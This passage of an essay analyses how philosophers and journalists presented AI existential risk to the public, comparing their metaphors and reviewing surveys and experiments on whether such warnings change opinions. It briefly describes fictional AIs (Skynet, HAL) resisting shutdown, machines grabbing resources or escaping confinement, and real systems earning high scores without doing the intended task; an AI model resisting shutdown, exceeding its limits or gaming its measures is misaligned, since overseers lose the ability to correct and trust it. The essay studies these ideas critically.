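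Telling the argument through Bostrom's life helps readers see where the ideas and the funding came from, including the $1.5 million his institute was about to receive from Musk. Readers also see him answer hostile questions, which his TED audience did not.

But a biography can lead readers to judge the man instead of his argument. A reader who finds cryonics and smoothie lunches ridiculous may dismiss the intelligence explosion because of them, even though I. J. Good described it before Bostrom was born. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that academics had avoided the topic because they didn't want to be confused with cranks. An admirer can make the opposite mistake and believe the argument because Bostrom seems brilliant. The scenes with Etzioni, Russell and Hinton help readers judge the argument much better than the forest and the smoothie do.

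A vivid story can also make one risk look bigger than others. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, one arts and humanities scholar praised the "wonderful stories" in the books of Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, but added that a risk that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one. Bostrom still links to the profile from his website as background, labelled "old".

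### Thirty years of the New York Times

Horvitz, who organised the Asilomar meeting, later tried to measure how newspapers had portrayed AI. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million articles that the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to rate each one on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic. The workers also ticked any hopes or concerns the paragraph mentioned, including loss of control, for which they were given Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples.

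The newspaper's coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level.

The finding about control relies on only 231 mentions in thirty years, or about eight a year. Fast and Horvitz also counted a paragraph if at least one of the three workers ticked the box. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out were false alarms. Requiring two ticks removed the false alarms but missed 41% of the real cases. False alarms make the level too high, but they would create a rising trend only if they became more common over time.

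Fast and Horvitz then trained a program to detect the same worry in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar rise. This is some evidence that the trend went beyond one newspaper, although Reddit users read and share newspaper articles.

None of this isolates the effect of Price's or Bostrom's writing, and neither do the later studies. AI coverage began to increase almost three years before Price and Tallinn's essay, and Fast and Horvitz said the cause of the increase was unclear. They noted that it followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting. Hawking's and Musk's warnings came in the same few years as Bostrom's book. Price's essay ran in the New York Times, so it may be one of the articles Fast and Horvitz counted.

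A later count suggests that AI safety did not come to dominate the news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to classify the harms described in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles, 37.3% mentioned social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1% mentioned malicious use, and only 20.0% mentioned safety, failures and limitations, a category that includes chatbots with weak safeguards as well as human extinction. Within this category, right-wing American outlets tended to write about catastrophe and left-wing ones about systems that don't work properly. The sample excludes paywalled articles, so it may not represent the biggest newspapers well.

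### Whether warnings change minds

The closest thing to a test of a talk like Bostrom's took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered objections and questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 filled in matching surveys before and after.

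The 89 respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster rose from about 50% to about 70%. That exaggerates the change, because they chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 respondents didn't change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

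The study had no control group, one of the two researchers gave the talk, and the audience had chosen to hear about the end of the world. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The study suggests that a short talk can briefly persuade some newcomers, but nobody checked whether they still agreed a month later.

Experts seem harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on AI and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings. One was "Myths and Moonshine", a popular piece from the same period as Bostrom's book, though by a computer scientist, Russell, who wrote it for Edge in 2014 as a reply to Lanier. Readers rated it the most convincing of the four, but none of the readings changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people continued past the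 reading, about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

Field also found that 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. People who knew such terms tended to worry more. Field suggested that cartoonish public versions of the argument, such as the Terminator, may partly explain why experts don't know the real one. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it.

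### Whether extinction crowds out everything else

Floridi and the editors of Nature had complained that talk of superintelligence distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI catastrophe, while others read about present harms or benefits, or read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content differed.

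The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. They didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

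The study's title is slightly stronger than these mixed results justify. Hoes put it better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments are still good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people who read about extinction stop caring about discrimination.

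They can't show what happens when editors, governments and charities decide where to spend limited time and money, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* points out. A minister who cares about both kinds of risk can still have only one bill to put before parliament. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk (2025)* questions another part of the complaint, that talk of extinction drives hype and investment. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear.

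When Khatchadourian asked Bostrom about researchers' growing interest in privacy, jobs and driverless cars, Bostrom feared that it would "swallow up" concern for the longer term. People who want the public to act on AI may have to accept some of this distraction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They argued that campaigns about extinction had failed to produce lasting public pressure. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI, so they have practical experience of the problem but also a stake in the findings.

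## How the pieces differ in metaphor, argument and claim

Price and Bostrom defended much the same case, but each piece argues for different parts of it and leaves the rest to an image.

| Piece | Author or interviewer | Main metaphor | Premises argued for | Strength of conclusion | Action asked of the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic interview, March 2012 | Andersen | Urn with a black ball | Future people count; some invention may prove disastrous | Extinction deserves priority; AI is one worry among several | None |
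| The Conversation essay, August 2012 | Price and Tallinn | Suspicious package | Machines can reach human level; they need not share human values | Suspicion makes sense even if the risk is very small | Stop treating the subject as science fiction; start safety research |
| Cambridge announcement, November 2012 | University press office, quoting Price | Pandora's box | Hardly any | AI might bring disaster, but nobody can be certain | Take the risks seriously enough to study them |
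| New York Times essay, January 2013 | Price | Mount Fuji, seat belt | Human intelligence is an accident of biology; machines can escape its limits | No compelling grounds for confidence | Encourage caution |
| Aeon essay, February 2013 | Andersen | Ants, hurricane | Natural dangers are small; machines need not have human motives; confinement may fail | AI may be the worst danger, a hypothesis held "lightly" | None |
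| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Bostrom | Sparrows and owl, paperclips | Nearly any goal can go with high intelligence; most goals give a reason to grab resources; control is hard | Disaster is likely unless somebody solves the control problem first | Work on control before anyone builds the machine |
| Edge answer, January 2015 | Bostrom | None | None (he referred readers to his other work) | Superintelligence could be the best or worst thing ever | Recruit talented researchers early |
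| TED talk, March 2015 | Bostrom | Train, Midas, smiles | Machines can far exceed people; intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals; off switches may fail | Only a machine that shares human values is safe | Solve the control problem in advance |
| New Yorker profile, November 2015 | Khatchadourian | Eurisko's sinking ships | Bostrom's premises, with objections from AI researchers | Open | None |

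Matthijs Maas listed 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023). He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what side effects it has. His list includes a brain, an alien, a slave, a weapon and electricity. It doesn't include gorillas, parcels or seat belts, because those images mostly describe the position people are in, as when the gorilla comparison puts people in the gorillas' place.

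Price and Bostrom often used a comparison as a reason to believe something, so their comparisons can be judged as good or bad reasons. Maas wrote that in some sense a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, which fits the policy debates he had in mind. People who call data "oil" tend to think that whoever extracts it owns it, while people who call it "sunlight" tend to think everybody should share it, and either picture may be useful. Maas suggested asking which features a metaphor emphasizes, which it hides, and what else somebody could have chosen. These questions are also a good way to test Price's and Bostrom's comparisons.

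*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) tests how far the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons holds. It holds in that both technologies may endanger whole societies. But nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, so a treaty designed for warheads may suit AI badly.

### Birds and brains

Price and Tallinn used birds and brains to make thinking machines seem possible. Birds showed that flight was possible, and brains show that nature has made a thinking thing out of ordinary matter. The comparison doesn't show when people might build a thinking machine or how it would work. Aeroplanes fly without feathers, and a thinking machine may work so differently from a brain that knowing about brains would do little to help us predict its behaviour.

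The philosophers could also have concluded from brains that an intelligent thing can care about creatures weaker than itself, since most people are kind to babies and many are kind to dogs. Price and Tallinn attributed human values to evolution, which computer programs don't share. But evolution also produced human intelligence, which they thought engineers might well reproduce. If engineers can reproduce intelligence, a pessimist needs a further argument that they will fail to reproduce values. Price and Tallinn didn't offer one, but Bostrom did when he said that digits of pi are much easier to measure than human flourishing.

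### Gorillas and ants

The gorillas, Dewey's ants and the bugs on the windscreen all illustrate how a machine could harm people without hating them. The comparisons apply well to machines, because a weaker party can lose everything to a stronger one that bears it no malice and hardly notices it.

What doesn't carry over is where the stronger party's interests come from. Humans wanted food and land long before they competed with gorillas for it. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* breaks a fuller version of the argument into steps:

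1. AI systems will pursue goals on their own.
2. People won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare.
3. The systems will be so competent that they gain the power to achieve their goals.

The gorilla comparison illustrates only the third step. It assumes the first two, because humans already had goals that nobody had designed to suit gorillas. A reader who finds the comparison convincing may therefore have accepted the most disputed claims without seeing an argument for them.

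*Ten arguments* also lists an objection that challenges another of Price and Tallinn's images, in which AI is like a badly behaved corporation, only much cleverer and faster. Corporations also pursue their own goals and can be more competent than any one person, yet they haven't taken over the world, and that needs an explanation. One possible explanation is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or call the police. This helps the pessimist's case, since a machine might need no employees. It also suggests keeping people in jobs where their refusal would matter, as a precaution.

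The conclusion also depends on which animal is chosen. Price noted in brackets in his New York Times essay that cockroaches and rats may have benefited from human success. Crows are much cleverer than pigeons, yet both are common in cities. So a species doesn't always suffer from having a cleverer neighbour, although few people would be happy with the prospect of humanity faring as rats have.

The gorilla comparison has lasted anyway. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2024) argued for rules and cooperation "to prevent humanity from being demoted to the status of gorillas". It then said that AI's future is in our hands because people will make it, which doesn't fit the comparison, since gorillas did not make humans.

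### Midas and the paperclips

Bostrom's examples of misdirected goals fall into two groups that are easy to confuse. In Midas, the smile machine and Andersen's heroin, somebody states a pleasant wish badly, and the harm is the wish's literal fulfilment. In the examples of paperclips, the digits of pi and Price's furniture factory, the goal is harmless even when taken literally. The harm, which in the furniture example is the end of humanity, comes from the resources the machine uses to achieve the goal.

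Readers who know only the Midas story may wrongly conclude that careful wording would solve the problem, and those who know only the paperclip example may mistakenly think that people just need to avoid silly goals.

Both kinds show a gap between a measure and its purpose that also occurs in AI. Engineers have since seen real systems earn high scores without doing what the scores were meant to reward. Two other features apply less easily to AI. Midas got only one wish, while developers can retrain a system many times. The machine in each example is also assumed to be powerful enough to do anything that would serve its goal, and that assumption needs its own argument.

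### Parcels and seat belts

The comparisons to a suspicious package and a seat belt are about the reader's decision, so they can work even if AI is nothing like a parcel or a car. The same argument for precaution applies to AI.

These comparisons persuade mostly through their numbers, which don't carry over to AI. Suppose a taxi ride carries a one in ten million chance of death, a seat belt halves it, and the passenger would otherwise live another 40 years. Buckling up then takes a couple of seconds and adds about a minute of life on average. People can easily see that this is worthwhile because they know roughly how dangerous cars are and that belts work. With AI, nobody knew how large the danger was or how much the research would reduce it. The same images would therefore be much weaker support for a major precaution, such as stopping AI research for decades, than for paying a few researchers'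 salaries.

### Uncertainty and the structure of goals

Price argued mainly from uncertainty and claimed no great expertise. He concluded only that nobody has good grounds for confidence, so a sceptic has to supply such grounds to refute him, and pointing out that experts disagree isn't enough. But his argument works nearly as well for the designer bacteria that worried his zoologist colleague, so it doesn't help a donor decide which danger to work on first. It also doesn't help an engineer decide what to change.

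Bostrom argued mainly from the structure of goals, by asking what a very capable agent would have reason to do. This argument gives engineers a problem to work on and doesn't depend on when such an agent is built, but it is more vulnerable to changes in how people build machines. The way developers now train chatbots makes his examples of machines that take instructions literally less realistic. It hardly affects Price's essay, because Price wrote very little about how machines would get their goals.

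Bostrom's argument can support Price's more modest claim even for a reader who doubts some of its premises. Bostrom's TED talk needs about eight premises. A reader who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up with a 17% chance that all eight are true. That is far more than Price needed for his claim that people have cause for concern, though it is nowhere near certainty of disaster.

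### What arrived only as an example

Good's intelligence explosion was presented to the public almost intact, because it takes only two or three sentences to explain. Its conditions were often left out, including Good's requirement that the machine be docile and Chalmers's caveat about diminishing returns. The precaution argument also reached the public, since people already reason this way when they buy insurance. The term "existential risk" became familiar, but most of the coverage used it to mean only extinction and omitted Bostrom's case of a civilisation that survives but never recovers.

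The orthogonality thesis appears in these pieces without its name. Andersen turns it into advice not to picture a machine as a cleverer version of yourself, and Bostrom's TED talk turns it into a definition of intelligence as skill at steering the future. Readers are less likely to dispute advice or a definition than a thesis.

The public pieces conveyed instrumental convergence least well. The academic claim covers agents with very different goals, but general readers mostly got single cases, such as a furniture factory or a paperclip maker. Dewey and Bostrom each said briefly that most goals would end badly for people if a machine pursued them strongly enough. A reader can answer a single case by proposing not to build that machine. Readers need to see two very different goals lead to the same behaviour to appreciate the claim that changing the goal may not help much. The public pieces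 also left out Bostrom's qualifications, such as his point that grabbing resources may not benefit an agent with equally strong rivals.

skluug, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum who claims no relevant expertise, pointed out that in the first two *Terminator* films, Skynet decides that people are a threat and fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down, but it doesn't hate anybody. In *2001*, HAL turns on the crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission. skluug concluded that people who worry about AI should stop telling the public that the danger is nothing like *Terminator*.

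skluug is right about the plot, and this makes the philosophers' complaints about the film look a little ironic. But newspapers printed a picture of a metal skeleton, which doesn't tell anyone its motive. Skynet is also a military system, so it can't show how a harmless goal becomes dangerous. HAL is the better example, because there is nothing wrong with wanting a mission to succeed.

### Philosophers' pieces and journalists' pieces

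Price and Bostrom ended their pieces with a request, usually for research. Andersen and Khatchadourian didn't ask their readers to do anything, which is normal for reporters. But Sandberg had said that a risk is worth worrying about only if people can do something about it, and a magazine reader could easily finish worried, with no idea what to do.

The philosophers also chose which objections to answer. Price answered people who want a definition of intelligence, and Bostrom answered people who would switch the machine off. In his book, Bostrom had also answered the objection that a very clever machine would know what its makers meant, but he left that objection out of his TED talk. A journalist can let opponents choose their own objections, but not all do. Khatchadourian did so with Etzioni and others, while Andersen interviewed only people connected with Bostrom's institute.

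Journalists were better at finding real examples. Bostrom and Price mostly invented theirs, while Khatchadourian found Eurisko, an actual program. Unlike the invented story of an AI that uses electrodes to make people smile, Eurisko is a case readers can check, and they can ask how far it supports the argument.

Philosophers who write their own text don't necessarily control the headline or the picture. Slate put an alarming headline on Bostrom's calm discussion of green aliens, and TED's description of his talk changed "may" to "will".

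### Whether the metaphors change minds

Most research on AI metaphors describes how people talk. *AI metaphor studies* (2025), an overview on the blog Making Science Public, covers several attempts to classify these metaphors. *From tools to thieves* (2025) analyses more than 12,000 metaphors for AI that Americans came up with. An experiment is needed to find out whether a metaphor changes anyone's opinion.

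Maas cites a 2011 study about crime. People who read that crime was a "beast" recommended law and order, while people who read that it was a "virus" put more emphasis on policies like those in public health. But most people in both groups favored law and order, so the metaphor changed the size of the majority without reversing it.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) came closest to testing the newspaper coverage of 2012. In March 2020 the researchers randomly assigned 1,936 American adults to one of 16 combinations of text and pictures. Some people read that AI could improve lives, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both and some neither. The pictures showed Alexa and Siri, friendly robots, or Skynet and another film villain, and one group saw none. Everyone then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which gave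 a score from 0 to 4 for support of AI.

Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful text and 2.41 after the frightening one. With a difference this small, a random reader of the hopeful text would be more supportive than a random reader of the frightening text only about 55% of the time. Support after either text did not differ significantly from support among people who read no text. The pictures had no clear effect on their own, but their combination with the texts did matter. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who got the frightening text with the film villains and highest (2.70) among those who got the hopeful text with Alexa and Siri.

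This suggests that the Terminator pictures may have mattered most beside text that was already alarming, as in much of the Cambridge coverage. But Bingaman and colleagues measured support for AI, and someone can think AI is dangerous and still want the research. Their frightening text, which they called a "Pandora's box" frame, also didn't mention a box, so they tested a warning rather than the metaphor.

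Anthropomorphic wording, which describes machines as if they were people, seems to matter even less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages about either chatbots or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, including whether people might lose control of AI, and 815 passed the reading test.

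Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and so can provide evidence of no effect. They found that the human-sounding words had little or no effect. The articles about catastrophe changed people's views substantially, even though only 97 people in the final sample read them. This is mildly reassuring about Bostrom's frequent use of words such as "treacherous", though the experiment used neutral explanations and a single reading. It also suggests that readers respond mainly to a direct statement that AI is dangerous.

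AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* tested whole arguments, including a "second species" argument that resembles the gorilla comparison. About 500 Americans in the main poll estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or severe loss of power, read one of eleven arguments, then estimated it again. About 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was only about 1.3 percentage points. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates more than "second species" did.

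I would not put much weight on that ranking, because only about 45 people read each argument, and the pollsters themselves called their work "small and scrappy". One of the eleven arguments was also a decoy, only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music, and people rated it the third most compelling.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a LessWrong post, reports that the most compelling of several stories had an identifiable victim harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That is the opposite of Bostrom's advice in The Atlantic to think about extinction in abstract terms. Both could be right, since a persuasive story can still be a poor guide to what will happen. The most compelling story was also invented, while the others came from news reports, and writers can make an invented story as frightening as they like.

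None of these experiments tested the same argument with and without the gorillas, or compared Midas with paperclips. Researchers could easily do both. They could then ask readers how worried they were and why the machine in the story did harm, to learn whether the metaphor had helped them understand the danger.

Objections may matter more than metaphors. In AI Impacts' first poll, each argument appeared with counterarguments underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on the whole. Kestin also raised counterarguments at the Harvard event that he and Soares studied, but 29 people raised their estimates and six lowered them. The Harvard audience had chosen to come, so the two groups aren't really comparable. But Soares was also there to answer the counterarguments, which nobody did in the poll. Bostrom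 likewise answered the off-switch objection in his TED talk, while readers of Searle's review got the objections without Bostrom's answers.
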